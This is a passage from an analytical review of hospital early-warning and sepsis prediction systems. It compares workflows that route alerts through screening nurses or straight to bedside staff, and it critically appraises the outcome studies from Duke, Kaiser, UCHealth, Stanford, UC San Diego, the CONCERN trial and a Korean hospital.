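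Another nurse said it would be hard to press a physician to start antibiotics because the two groups didn't work together and the physicians didn't really know who the nurses were. She thought it would be different if she were physically in the department. Neither Sandhu and colleagues nor the Duke team describes a way for a worried nurse to take a disagreement to another physician. By contrast, UCHealth's remote physicians can start treatment themselves.

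Some physicians had the opposite worry, that the call would make them more responsible. At the start, nurses heard physicians ask whether the programme was some kind of "lawsuit" exercise. These physicians feared that a patient they decided not to treat could later develop sepsis and sue them for malpractice. Sandhu and colleagues don't report any such lawsuits. But a recorded alert and a physician's decision not to act on it could plausibly become evidence in one, and that could make physicians more likely to give antibiotics to patients who don't need them.

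The Duke team accepted responsibility for the software ("we built it, we own it"). A governance committee met monthly, and an outside board monitored safety. The attending physician remained responsible for the diagnosis. These arrangements don't cover the time between the alert and the diagnosis. If a nurse waits for more results, or can't reach a physician who is resuscitating someone, the patient loses time even though everyone has followed the rules. One nurse said it could take an hour or two to get through to a physician, which is up to half of the model's four-hour warning.

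### Removing a charge nurse and a snooze function

Duke changed two parts of the workflow during the pilot. The first was follow-up after the physician had ordered treatment. At first, if antibiotics were overdue, the rapid response nurse called the charge nurse who managed arrivals in the emergency department, and the charge nurse was supposed to tell the bedside nurse. Sendak and colleagues concluded that the information needed to go straight to the person giving the care, so the rapid response nurse began calling the bedside nurse instead.

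A physician had already ordered the antibiotics, so the charge nurse didn't have to judge whether the patient needed them. Relaying the message through the charge nurse could therefore lose or delay it without improving it. Removing this step had little downside, except that the charge nurse lost their overview of the department.

The calls to physicians had a similar problem, which Duke didn't remove in the same way. Nurses called only the attending physician, who then had to find and tell both the resident (a physician in training) and the bedside nurse. One physician said tracking them down would be burdensome in a department where everyone was moving between patients. Duke started showing in the electronic record which physician to call first. This helps the nurse reach the right physician, but that physician still has to tell the others.

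The second change removed the "snooze" function, which had let the nurse hide a patient for 12 hours in the first version of the app. The second version kept every patient visible on one of the lists.

Twelve hours was a long time in this setting. The model predicted sepsis only four hours ahead, and the median patient with sepsis spent 11.6 hours in the emergency department. A nurse who snoozed such a patient soon after arrival could therefore have hidden the card for the rest of the stay. Sendak and colleagues don't report any patient who came to harm this way, but the next nurse would have had trouble noticing a mistaken decision. In the new version, someone who looks at the Screened list can see that a yellow card has turned red. The nurse has more cards to look through, which seems a minor drawback at this volume.

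A hospital can limit repeated alerts without hiding patients from staff. After an alert, Duke's newer deterioration system sends no more about that patient for six hours. That is one such compromise if staff can still see the patient's current risk elsewhere.

### Results of the clinical study

Duke planned a before-and-after study of Sepsis Watch, registered as NCT03655626. The main outcome was whether patients received the recommended treatments on time. The secondary outcomes included length of stay, intensive care and deaths in hospital, and the team planned to check for overtreatment. They considered randomising patients but feared that staff who had learned to use the system would also treat the comparison group differently. Duke University lists the study as completed with 32,003 patients, but the registry entry contains no results.

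Claims that appeared before the results were due rest on weaker evidence. Hao reported that Sepsis Watch had dramatically reduced deaths from sepsis, based on anecdotal evidence from managers and clinicians. In *Sepsis Watch*, from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI), one of the institute's leaders of the pilot cites federal data indicating that the rate of completing the three-hour treatments was double the average of the previous two years. The team's own baseline rate was 51%, which can't double, so the federal figure must be based on different patients or a different measure. DIHI doesn't give the two rates being compared.

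A later review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, credits Sepsis Watch with improving treatment but cites rates from before the system's launch: 62% for antibiotics and 90% for blood cultures.

Even a clear improvement in the registered study would leave the nurse's contribution uncertain. Duke introduced the model, the rules, the calls, the tracking and a sepsis campaign at the same time, so comparing periods can't separate their effects. To isolate the nurse's effect, Duke would have to keep the same model and compare nurse calls with alerts sent directly to physicians.

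### What other hospitals adopted

In June 2019 Duke extended Sepsis Watch to the emergency departments of its two community hospitals. DIHI describes the workflows as tailored to each site but doesn't explain what the nurses do differently. Physicians in the pilot had expected the programme to be more useful in hospitals like these, where staff might see less sepsis, and for residents still learning.

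The registry entry also describes a second phase in which the rapid response team could order treatment under an agreed protocol. This would save time when a physician is hard to reach. It would also allow a nurse who otherwise only relays alerts to act on a false alarm. The reports on the pilot don't establish whether Duke made this change.

Duke licensed the model to the company Cohere Med in July 2019. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 past visits to four emergency sites of another system, Summa Health. The area under the curve was between 0.906 and 0.960, so the model ranked patients well. But the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.177 to 0.252, which suggests that most alerts would be false at many thresholds, and someone at Summa would still have to deal with them.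 A test on past records can't show whether physicians at Summa would answer a nurse's call, and Elish told Hao that Duke's success depended on developing the system for one particular department.

### Who can review the basis of an alert

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. Sendak and colleagues say they worked with regulatory officials to make sure Sepsis Watch qualified as decision support and not as a diagnostic device.

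It is unclear who at Duke could have done this review. The developers had prioritized accuracy over explanations, and they warned clinicians in a fact sheet that the model could not provide a rationale for a high score. The nurse saw the score and the chart but not how they were connected, and the physician, who made the decision, didn't see the app.

Duke's case is stronger if the "basis" means the patient's condition than if it means how the model got from the patient's record to a score of 60%, because the physician could examine the patient and read the same record. A nurse's chart review helps the physician understand the patient's condition but can't explain how the model reached its score. The Food and Drug Administration has issued further guidance on decision support since Duke's pilot, so a hospital planning a similar system can't rely on the team's 2020 conclusion, even if it puts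 a nurse between the model and the physician.

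## Patient outcomes where a team receives the alerts first

Escobar and colleagues ran the largest study of patients whose alerts go to a screening team. They evaluated Kaiser's programme and found fewer deaths after hospitals started it. A much smaller randomised trial in St. Louis sent alerts to a rapid response nurse and found no difference in deaths. The two projects changed very different things, which may partly explain why their results differ.

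### Deaths after an alert at Kaiser

Kaiser extended the programme to 19 hospitals in stages, with the first starting on 1 August 2016 and the last on 14 January 2019. Escobar and colleagues studied the 548,838 adult stays that began on ordinary or step-down wards between August 2015 and February 2019. They recalculated the hourly risk scores from stored records in the same way for every hospital, so they could identify patients who would have triggered an alert at a hospital that didn't have the programme yet.

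Patients reached the alert threshold in 43,949 hospitalisations. The programme was running in 15,487 of these. In the other 28,462, the patient received usual care and nobody saw an alert.

| Patients who reached the threshold | Programme running | Not yet running | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% | 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90) |
| Went to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% | 0.91 (0.84 to 0.98) |
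| Average stay of survivors | 6.5 days | 7.2 days | 1.07 (1.03 to 1.11) |
| Alive, out of hospital and not readmitted at 30 days | 66.3% | 62.5% | 1.04 (1.02 to 1.06) |

The intensive care percentages cover the whole hospital stay, while the adjusted ratio covers the 30 days after the alert. The length-of-stay ratio compares discharge rates, so a value above 1 means patients left sooner.

Most of the comparison patients came from an earlier period than the programme patients. If deaths after an alert were falling anyway, the programme would look better than it was. Escobar and colleagues therefore included a curve for the general trend in their statistical model, along with the hospital, the patient's age, diagnosis and severity of illness, and the size and timing of the first alert. The adjustment reduced the estimated fall in mortality from 23% to 16%. The trend probably explains much of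 that change, because the two groups had nearly identical average scores for physiological instability on admission (about 98 on a scale that runs to 414).

Escobar and colleagues excluded the two pilot hospitals from their main analysis, although AHRQ PSNet mistakenly describes those two as the intervention group. Each of the other 19 hospitals supplied patients to both the intervention and comparison groups, so the researchers could compare each hospital with its own past.

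Escobar and colleagues estimate that the programme was associated with 520 fewer deaths a year. A Kaiser Permanente page for staff goes further and credits the system with saving 520 lives a year over the three and a half years of the study. That can't be a count of lives saved during the study, because most of the hospitals didn't have the programme for most of that time. The paper reports a difference in mortality of 3.8 percentage points, and 3.8% of 15,487 is about 590 deaths over the entire period, even if the programme caused the whole difference. The yearly figure is a projection for all 19 hospitals. It may be a little high, since the paper's figures of 3.0 deaths avoided per 1,000 patients and about 153,000 hospitalisations a year give about 460.

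At all 19 hospitals, unadjusted mortality was lower after the programme started. The evidence is weaker for the late starters, since the first three hospitals supplied almost half of the programme patients and the last six only about 7%. Some of the largest falls were at hospitals with very little data, such as one where mortality fell from 23% to 9%, with the later figure based on 109 hospitalisations.

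Incomplete follow-up may have exaggerated those late falls in mortality. Escobar and colleagues assumed a favourable outcome for any patient whose outcome they didn't know. If follow-up ended with the study in February 2019, it was incomplete for patients with an alert in the final month, when every hospital had the programme. That would affect about 1,000 patients, of whom perhaps 200 died within 30 days. Even if half of those deaths went unrecorded, measured mortality in the programme group would be only about 0.6 percentage points too low.

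Escobar and colleagues also repeated the analysis with all 21 hospitals, going back to November 2012, and report similar results. They had planned to count deaths within 90 days but switched to 30 because Kaiser wanted an answer sooner. The switch doesn't seem to have produced the result, because the hazard ratio for death was 0.83 over the whole follow-up, which had a median of 0.8 years.

### Patients who had no alert

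A nurse who is answering an alert has less time for other patients. Escobar and colleagues therefore looked for harm in the 504,889 hospitalisations in which the patient never reached the threshold. They found no sign that these patients died more often within 30 days of admission (adjusted ratio 0.97, 0.93 to 1.02). The patients went to intensive care slightly less often (0.94, 0.89 to 0.99) and left hospital slightly later (discharge ratio 0.98, 0.97 to 0.99). Escobar and colleagues had the resources to check only a few outcomes, so they could have missed other kinds of harm.

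These patients are also a useful test of the main result. If care at Kaiser had simply been improving for everyone, deaths should have fallen clearly among them too, and they didn't. However, a general improvement might have helped the sickest patients most.

The fall in intensive care admissions among patients who had no alert is harder to interpret, because an alert can't have caused it. It might come from the rapid response nurses' rounds of high-risk patients, or from a trend that the statistical model didn't fully adjust for.

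### What else Kaiser changed

Escobar and colleagues compared no programme with a whole programme that gave each hospital the model, the remote nurses and the dedicated rapid response nurses all at once. The programme also included training, new documentation and, according to AHRQ PSNet, palliative care seven days a week. None of the 19 hospitals had the model without the remote nurses, so the study can't show how much they contributed. A rapid response nurse on every shift might have prevented just as many deaths if the software had sent the alerts directly to that nurse.

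Even the effect of the whole package is less certain than the narrow confidence interval suggests. Kaiser randomised the starting order only for the three hospitals where it expected the most bad outcomes, and these started first. It scheduled the other 16 by geography and the availability of set-up teams. Hospitals that started early for these practical reasons might also have been improving faster. Escobar and colleagues say they had neither the technical means nor the organisation's approval to randomise individual patients.

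Escobar and colleagues compared vital-sign measurements, therapies and changes in care directives (patients' recorded wishes about resuscitation) and found no clinically significant differences, which makes it hard to see why fewer patients died.

The measures may have been too coarse. An early visit from an experienced nurse could change when a treatment starts without changing whether the patient gets it, and Escobar and colleagues couldn't establish exactly when clinicians acted. Something outside the programme may also have lowered mortality, and they couldn't rule out "broad institutional cultural change". They found that patients in the programme were less likely to die without a referral to palliative care. This benefits people who are dying, but it doesn't explain why there were fewer deaths.

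### A randomised trial in St. Louis

*A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* avoids the problem of trends over time, because both groups were in the same hospital at the same time. Marin Kollef and his colleagues ran it on eight medical wards of Barnes-Jewish Hospital, a 1,250-bed teaching hospital, from January to May 2013. An earlier trial there, *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration*, had sent alerts to the wards' nurse managers without improving outcomes. The 2013 trial sent them to the rapid response team.

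Of 4,731 patients admitted to the wards, 571 triggered an alert. A computer randomly assigned 286 of them to have their alerts sent to the rapid response nurse's mobile phone. For the other 285, the software stored the alerts and hid them from all clinical staff.

There was no separate screener. The rapid response nurse had no other clinical duties and had instructions to respond within 20 minutes. The nurse assessed the patient with the Modified Early Warning Score, a point score similar to NEWS, and then discussed the next steps with the team's physician or the patient's own. The team considered the goals of care, drugs, diagnostic tests and "damage control", such as oxygen or fluids. It could leave the patient's care unchanged, have staff take vital signs more often, move the patient to intensive care or call for emergency resuscitation.

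| | Alert sent to the nurse (286) | Alert hidden (285) |
|---|---|---|
| Went to intensive care | 17.8% | 18.2% |
| Died in hospital | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Average hospital stay | 8.4 days | 9.4 days |
| Went on to a nursing home or long-term hospital | 26.9% | 26.3% |
| Returned to hospital within 30 days | 18.5% | 21.8% |
| Received new antibiotics within 24 hours | 32.2% | 42.5% |
| Rapid response nurse called the patient's physician | 28.7% | 19.6% |

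The alerts made no detectable difference to intensive care transfers or deaths. The shorter stay was statistically significant (P = 0.038), but it was one of several outcomes measured, so it could be due to chance. The result is somewhat more credible because Kaiser's patients also had shorter stays. Patients in the alert group received fewer new antibiotics even though infection was about equally common in both groups, and Kollef's team couldn't explain why.

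### Why the trial and the Kaiser study disagree

The trial was far too small to detect a benefit like Kaiser's. Its planners designed it to detect a fall in intensive care transfers from 20% to 12%, a relative reduction of 40%, whereas Kaiser's adjusted relative reduction was 9%. There were 21 deaths in one group and 22 in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 16% relative reduction from a mortality of 7.7%, a trial would need about 6,800 patients in each group. The 95% interval for the odds ratio of death (the odds with alerts divided by the odds without) runs from 0.51 to 1.76, so the result is compatible with Kaiser's benefit, no effect or serious harm.

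Even a larger trial of this design might have found a smaller benefit than Kaiser did, because both groups in St. Louis had the same rapid response nurse. Ward nurses could call the team about any patient, and calls from the eight wards rose from 121 in 2009 to 415 in 2012. The trial therefore tested what alerts add to a team that is already staffed and busy, whereas Kaiser's program included the dedicated nurse. If that nurse produces most of the benefit, there should be fewer deaths at Kaiser and little difference between the groups in St. Louis, which is what happened. The same staff also looked after both groups in St. Louis, so anything they learned from patients with alerts could have helped the other group.

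The alerts also changed care surprisingly little. The rapid response nurse called the physician for 29% of the patients whose alerts were delivered, compared with 20% of those whose alerts were hidden. Kaiser's protocol has the nurse call the physician after every alert that reaches the hospital. The St. Louis nurse was in effect screening the alerts with a point score, a cruder tool than the model. The score uses only a few vital signs, while the model used 36 variables, so a patient with a worrying combination of laboratory results could easily look fine on the score. Many of the patients who went to intensive care probably did look fine when the nurse arrived, because the median alert for this group came 27 hours before the transfer.

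The model also did worse than its developers had expected. They had predicted that 75 of every 1,000 patients would have alerts and that 30 of those would need intensive care. In the trial, about 121 per 1,000 had alerts, and only about 22 of those went to intensive care. The nurse therefore had more false alarms than planned.

Intensive care transfer was a poor main outcome, as Kollef's team acknowledges. An early transfer may be what a good alert should lead to. Counting deaths within 30 days would avoid this problem, but the trial would need many more patients.

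*Mortality and Length of Stay Trends* (Kollef, Heard and colleagues, 2016) followed eight medical wards at the same hospital after it introduced a rapid response system in 2006 and began adding alerts in 2009. Mortality fell year by year until 2014. Samuel Nadler, a physician who reviewed the study for Relias Media, concluded that the alerts didn't seem to add anything to the existing system and took up time and resources. Someone who saw only the yearly figures could easily have credited the alerts with the improvement. Kaiser's evidence is better because its hospitals started using alerts on different dates, so Escobar and colleagues could estimate the trend separately from the alerts' effect.

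### Sepsis deaths at UCHealth

UCHealth's remote team can start treatment as well as pass on alerts. *The Case for Virtual Sepsis Surveillance and Intervention* (Davis, Faruki and colleagues, 2022) compared 335 cases of sepsis that developed in hospital before the programme with 231 that developed afterwards. The median time to antibiotics fell from 92 to 59 minutes, and mortality fell from 30% to 21%. With so few patients, the true fall in mortality could be anywhere between about 2 and 16 percentage points.

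Healthcare Innovation reported a 30% decrease in sepsis mortality. This appears to be the same fall, from 30% to 21%, expressed as a share of the earlier rate. If so, it applies only to patients who developed sepsis after admission.

The study had no control group, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed. UCHealth had already been trying other ways to improve sepsis care, including an alert programme that sent staff quickly to the bedside. The study also can't separate the effect of screening from that of faster treatment orders, because the remote team did both. Closer surveillance may have added milder cases to the count. Mortality can also fall after a hospital introduces sepsis alerts without a remote team like UCHealth's. The meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* found that alerts were associated with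 19% lower mortality across 18 studies, although those studies covered emergency patients.

Faster antibiotics probably account for only part of the improvement. Amy Hassell, the centre's chief nursing officer, says in a recent UCHealth announcement that mortality typically improves by 10% for every hour gained. If that means a tenth fewer deaths, a gain of 33 minutes would lower mortality from 30% to about 28%. UCHealth also gave fluids 63 minutes sooner and took blood cultures 59 minutes sooner, which may also have helped.

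UCHealth now says that at least 1,000 fewer of its patients die of sepsis each year than would at hospitals with average mortality, a difference five times as large as five years ago. This comparison can't show how much the remote team contributed. The number also grows as UCHealth acquires hospitals, and the hospital featured in the announcement joined in 2023.

### Remote nurses in intensive care at Penn State

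In *Impact of virtual ICU implementation on clinical outcomes*, Nguyen, Hazard and Bonavia (2026) studied a remote service at Penn State's medical centre in Hershey, Pennsylvania. Software calculates each patient's risk of respiratory failure or unstable circulation and displays it to a team of 23 critical care nurses, who cover about 187 beds. The nurses contact the bedside team when a score or the patient's overall condition worries them.

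The study included 530 patients who spent at least 12 hours on a ventilator, 266 of them between October 2022 and April 2023 and 264 in the same months a year later. Average time in intensive care fell from 232 to 198 hours, and average time on a ventilator from 110 to 90 hours. The share of patients who needed drugs to support their blood pressure for 12 hours or more fell from 55% to 43%. Hospital mortality was 33% in the first period and 25% in the second, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.064).

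The remote team may already have been working during the first period, which Nguyen and colleagues call the "initial implementation period" in some places and the pre-implementation period in others. If so, they compared a new team with an experienced one, and the study provides no evidence about the effect of introducing a team.

Nguyen and colleagues also lacked standard severity scores for individual patients and reliable figures for bedside staffing. Severity or staffing could have changed between the two winters. The company that makes the software supplied the data, which didn't include how often the remote nurses intervened. The improvement came mainly from the surgical intensive care unit, with no significant change in the neurological or step-down units. The researchers suggest that surgical patients deteriorate in ways that the software can detect and that staff can treat by protocol,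 whereas neurological care depends more on bedside examinations and scans.

Besides screening, the nurses provided nearly 6,000 hours of direct support to bedside staff in 2024 and did almost 500 admission assessments. Experienced nurses who take on that much work could improve care even if their alerts were useless. Intensive care patients have much closer bedside monitoring than ward patients, so the results may not apply to wards.

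Other research on remote intensive care is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Pereira and colleagues that found no reduction in deaths or time in intensive care. They also cite reviews that found benefits more likely when the remote team could make treatment decisions, as UCHealth's physicians can.

### What a team costs

Escobar and colleagues don't report what the Kaiser programme cost, and Nguyen and colleagues at Penn State plan to study costs later. Kaiser had 4.2 full-time rapid response nurses per hospital, or about 80 posts at 19 hospitals. If we assume each post costs $200,000 a year, the total is roughly $16 million. That is about $31,000 for each of the 520 deaths avoided, before adding the remote nurses, the software and palliative care. If the programme caused only a tenth of the difference in deaths, the figure is about $310,000. Uncertainty about how much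 of the difference the programme caused therefore affects its estimated value much more than the exact salaries do.

Shorter stays could pay for part of this, but the Kaiser results don't clearly show that a screening team frees beds. About 12,000 hospitalisations a year at the 19 hospitals reached the threshold, and a 7% higher discharge rate among those patients would free roughly 6,000 bed-days. But patients without alerts, who accounted for about 141,000 hospitalisations a year, had a 2% lower discharge rate, which would use up roughly 9,000 bed-days. Both bed-day estimates are crude, and the slower discharges may have nothing to do with the programme.

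The cost also depends on what a hospital already has. The Colorado Sun describes UCHealth's surveillance centre as a multimillion-dollar facility. UCHealth justified the expense on the grounds that its new community hospitals needed heart monitoring and intensive care support anyway, and it added sepsis screening later. Screening may add little cost for a hospital system that already has such a centre, but a system without one would first have to pay for the building, equipment and round-the-clock staff.

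*Surviving Sepsis With Tele-ICU Surveillance*, published by the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses, describes a cheaper arrangement in which remote intensive care nurses screen patients for sepsis. They began with a 100-bed hospital and later added a 700-bed one. They had expected to need more staff, but the number of alerts fell and the same number of nurses could cover both hospitals. The unit guarantees screening only from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m., when it can easily staff the work. Patients who deteriorate at night, when fewer people are on the ward to notice, may not benefit.

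The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports that Duke's new deterioration model sends 8.7 notifications a day to the charge nurse of the hospital's response team. This arrangement avoids the cost of a separate remote team.

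## Patient outcomes where alerts go straight to bedside staff

Many hospitals have no screening team and send a model's alerts to the nurses and physicians already looking after the patient. Duke did this with its early warning score, and nurses dismissed most of the alerts, but that score was both inaccurate and very noisy. Four studies of newer systems give direct delivery a fairer test:

| Place | Who saw the alert | How many alerts | What staff did | Compared with | Deaths |
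|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | The patient's nurse and physician | 771 patients in 22 months | Had instructions to hold a huddle | Patients just below the threshold | No clear difference |
| UC San Diego | The emergency nurse | 235 a month | Acknowledged 94%, passed on about 55% | The two years before | 9.5%, against 11.4% expected |
| Four hospitals in the CONCERN trial | Everyone treating the patient | A coloured icon for every patient | Nothing required | Units without the icon | Hazard ratio 0.64 |
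| Inha University Hospital, Korea | Everyone using the record | 2,906 admissions in a year | Responded to 48% within 24 hours | Alerts with no response | 1.7%, against 2.7% |

Only the CONCERN researchers assigned the alerts at random. The Korean hospital is a mixed case, because a rapid response team also reviewed the alerts during the day on weekdays.

### Stanford: an alert that starts a huddle

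Stanford Hospital uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 that the record system recalculates every 15 minutes from 31 measurements. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes how the hospital tested the index on 6,232 stays between January and May 2020. These stays included 152 unplanned transfers to intensive care or calls to the rapid response team. The hospital counted a prediction as correct only if the event came 6 to 18 hours later, since a shorter warning would leave staff too little time to prevent it.

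At the chosen threshold of 65, sensitivity and positive predictive value were both 20%, so the alert would have missed about 120 of the 152 events. The model ranked patients only moderately well (an area under the curve of 0.70), so the hospital hid the exact scores and instead showed clinicians a high-risk flag, with a statement that such patients have a 1 in 5 chance of needing the rapid response team or intensive care in the next 6 to 18 hours.

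When a patient's score reaches 65, the software alerts the nurse and the physician. They judge whether the alert makes sense, then meet briefly to go through a checklist. They agree on the likely reason for the deterioration, check things like the patient's breathing and resuscitation wishes, and decide what to change now and what to do if the patient gets worse. The protocol doesn't require any particular treatment.

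*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, by Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, covers four general medical wards in 2021 and 2022. The 771 patients over the threshold work out to about one per ward every two or three days, allowing for the wards' different start dates. Staff can hold a huddle that often, but they couldn't have held one every time Duke's old alert fired.

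Gallo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design. A patient whose score peaks at 66 is hardly sicker than one whose score peaks at 64, but only the first triggers an alert. They fitted a line to the outcomes on each side of the alert threshold of 65 and measured the jump between the two lines at that point. Patients just above the threshold were 10.4 percentage points less likely than those just below it to need the rapid response team, go to intensive care or have a cardiac arrest (95% interval 0.8 to 20.1). The same analysis of patients on these wards before the alerts began found no significant jump, which makes the result more believable.

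The result is still fragile because it rests on 953 patients within 7 points of the threshold, and when the researchers included patients more than 9 points away, the interval no longer excluded zero. The study provides almost no evidence about mortality, since the estimated reduction in deaths was 0.4 points, with an interval from 6.4 points fewer to 5.6 points more. The main outcome is also hard to interpret because the alert brings a nurse and a physician together. If they settle the problem themselves, they don't need to call the rapid response team, and the outcome improves whether or not the patient does better.

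Gallo and colleagues point out that they tested the model, alert and huddle together. The huddle may have had more effect than the model, given how few events the model predicts.

### UC San Diego: the emergency nurse decides

COMPOSER, the sepsis model at UC San Diego, predicts whether an emergency patient will develop sepsis within four hours. The developers set its alert threshold for a sensitivity of 80%, which had given a positive predictive value of 20% in earlier tests. When a nurse opens the chart of a patient above the threshold, a notice appears with the main factors behind the prediction. The nurse can answer that no infection is suspected, that treatment or tests are already in progress, or that they will notify the physician immediately.

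Two departments with about 100,000 visits a year had 235 alerts a month, or about eight a day, and each nurse saw fewer than two a month. Nurses left only 5.9% unanswered, and that rate stayed steady over the five-month study. A click shows only that the nurse noticed the alert, and five months may be too short for fatigue to develop. But the contrast with Duke suggests that sending alerts directly to bedside staff can work if the alerts are rare.

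In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina and colleagues compared 1,152 septic patients treated after the alerts began in December 2022 with 5,065 treated in the preceding 705 days. They estimate that the alerts lowered the in-hospital death rate by 1.9 percentage points (0.3 to 3.5), or 22 fewer deaths in five months.

Mortality fell from 10.3% before the alerts to 9.5% afterwards. This 0.8-point fall could easily be due to chance. The other 1.1 points of the estimated 1.9-point reduction come from a statistical forecast that mortality would have risen to 11.4% without the alerts. The forecast takes account of season, patient numbers, severity and COVID-19, and a rise in winter is plausible. But the earlier period contained only two winters, both during the pandemic, so it gives little evidence of what a normal winter looks like.

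The size of the effect is also hard to explain. Nurses received about 1,120 alerts during the study. If 20% were true, about 225 septic patients had an alert, and preventing 22 deaths among them would lower their mortality by ten percentage points. Those 22 would be nearly all the deaths expected in an average group of 225 septic patients. The alerts may have been more accurate in practice, or the patients sicker than average. Boussina and colleagues also suggest that the project may have made staff more watchful for sepsis in general, in which case patients who never had an alert could have benefited too.

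The proposed explanation for the benefit is that septic patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse promised to notify the physician. After adjustment, these patients got antibiotics about 20 hours sooner than patients whose nurse left the alert unanswered. But patients whose nurse said treatment was already in progress also got them about 19 hours sooner than the unanswered group. The faster treatment may therefore mainly reflect that somebody had recognised the sepsis, with or without the model.

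The improvement in mortality was significant only at the hospital that serves mostly poorer patients, not at the specialist centre. Across both hospitals, the share of patients who received the full set of recommended treatments rose from 48% to 53%. The study didn't examine patients who turned out not to have sepsis, so it can't show how many received unnecessary antibiotics. The journal published an *Author Correction* in 2024, so hospitals relying on the exact figures should check them against it.

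### CONCERN: showing physicians what nurses have noticed

Nurses who worry about a patient tend to check on them more often and write more in the record. The CONCERN model uses these patterns in nurses' documentation to predict deterioration over the next 24 hours. It shows the result as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, where every nurse and prescriber treating the patient can see it. The icon updates hourly, doesn't interrupt anyone and doesn't require a response.

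This reverses the usual order of the two screens, because the bedside nurse assesses the patient before the model calculates anything. A remote screener can't see what worried the nurse, but software can detect the nurse's extra visits. The physician may learn a lot from the icon, even if the nurse learns nothing new.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomised 74 wards and intensive care units in four hospitals, half to the CONCERN icon and half to usual care, in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*. Across 60,893 hospital stays, patients in units with the icon had a lower risk of death (adjusted hazard ratio 0.64, 0.53 to 0.78) and slightly less sepsis, but 25% more unplanned transfers to intensive care. Rates of cardiac arrest and readmission did not differ significantly. Columbia University Irving Medical Center announced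 the trial's publication in Nature Medicine the following year, in *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

This is the strongest result for direct delivery, and randomisation avoids many of the problems in the other studies. NEJM Journal Watch reports crude death rates of 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without, or one death avoided for every 250 patients. That slightly overstates the icon's benefit, because 12 intensive care units ended up by chance in the usual-care group and only nine in the icon group. Applying the adjusted hazard ratio to the 0.95% rate gives about one death avoided for every 300 patients.

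Rossetti and colleagues also stopped following each patient at the first bad event, so someone who went unexpectedly to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer, not a death. The icon increased transfers, which would have left some deaths out of the count, but this can't explain the whole drop in deaths. The icon group had about 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers than it would have had at the usual-care rates. Even if all 58 extra patients had died, more than half of the difference in deaths would remain.

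A more worrying possibility is that the icon changed which deaths were counted. The trial excluded anyone who had a do-not-resuscitate order before their first bad event. If a red icon prompted staff to discuss a dying patient's wishes earlier, that patient could be excluded before dying, while a similar patient in usual care stayed in the trial and counted as a death. Counting all deaths in each group, whatever event came first, would settle both questions.

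The original report of the trial gave an 11.2% reduction in average length of stay. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a correction that reduces the difference to about 4%, but still describes the trial as showing a lower risk of death.

### The Korean study: comparing staff who responded with staff who didn't

At Inha University Hospital in South Korea, software called DeepCARS uses four vital signs to estimate the risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours. Staff see the score in the patient's record and can decide whether to act on it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, followed 35,627 ward admissions in 2023. The score reached the alert threshold of 95 in 2,906 of them.

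Staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours of the first alert in 1,409 cases. Among these patients, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of those who received only usual care. After adjustment, the risk of arrest was 46% lower and the risk of death in hospital 35% lower.

These figures can't be taken as the effect of responding, because a patient had to get through the time before the response without an arrest in order to count as having had one. Suppose that 1,000 patients have an alert and 20 of them will have an arrest, 10 in the first 12 hours and 10 later. Staff plan to visit a random half of the patients 12 hours after the alert, and the visits are useless:

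| | Visited | Not visited |
|---|---|---|
| Patients staff planned to visit or leave | 500 | 500 |
| Moved because they had an arrest before the visit | −5 | +5 |
| Patients in the final group | 495 | 505 |
| Arrests in the final group | 5 | 15 |
| Arrest rate | 1.0% | 3.0% |

The useless visits seem to prevent two-thirds of arrests because of immortal time bias. Park and colleagues' survival curves have the same bias, because the clock starts at the response for one group and at the alert for the other. The bias would be small if most responses came within an hour or so.

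The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to the alert. Patients without a response were two years older on average and had worse scores on admission, although their scores at the time of the alert were slightly better. Many had been admitted when the rapid response team was off duty. The team reviewed every alert and advised ward staff from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays. The study therefore partly compares hours with a screening team to hours without one, but nights and weekends also have fewer staff of every other kind. Park and colleagues adjusted for the weekday of admission but not for the hour of the alert, and they had no data on other illnesses.

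The paper also reports that bad outcomes were ten times as common when the response took 20 to 24 hours as when it took less than four. The delay may not have caused this difference, since staff who had ignored an alert for most of a day may finally have come because the patient was visibly getting worse. The numbers are also very small, since only 15 patients in the whole response group had an arrest.

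Matching patients on their recorded characteristics gave similar results, but can't remove bias caused by how the groups were defined. Several of the researchers work for VUNO, which makes the software, and the team registered the study almost a year after it ended. A randomised trial at several hospitals is under way.

The study is more useful as a description of optional alerts. Staff acted on about half of the alerts within a day. Two-thirds of the ward's cardiac arrests (46 of 70) were in patients who had had an alert, but 98% of patients with an alert had no arrest on the ward.

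### The bedside nurse becomes the filter

These hospitals still screened alerts, but bedside staff did the screening. At UC San Diego, emergency nurses had to look at 235 patients a month and decide which ones needed a physician. At Stanford, Holdsworth and colleagues instructed nurses to check the alert clinically before contacting the physician. In the Korean study, staff who judged that a patient needed nothing were also screening, although nobody recorded whether staff who did not act had made that judgement or missed the alert.

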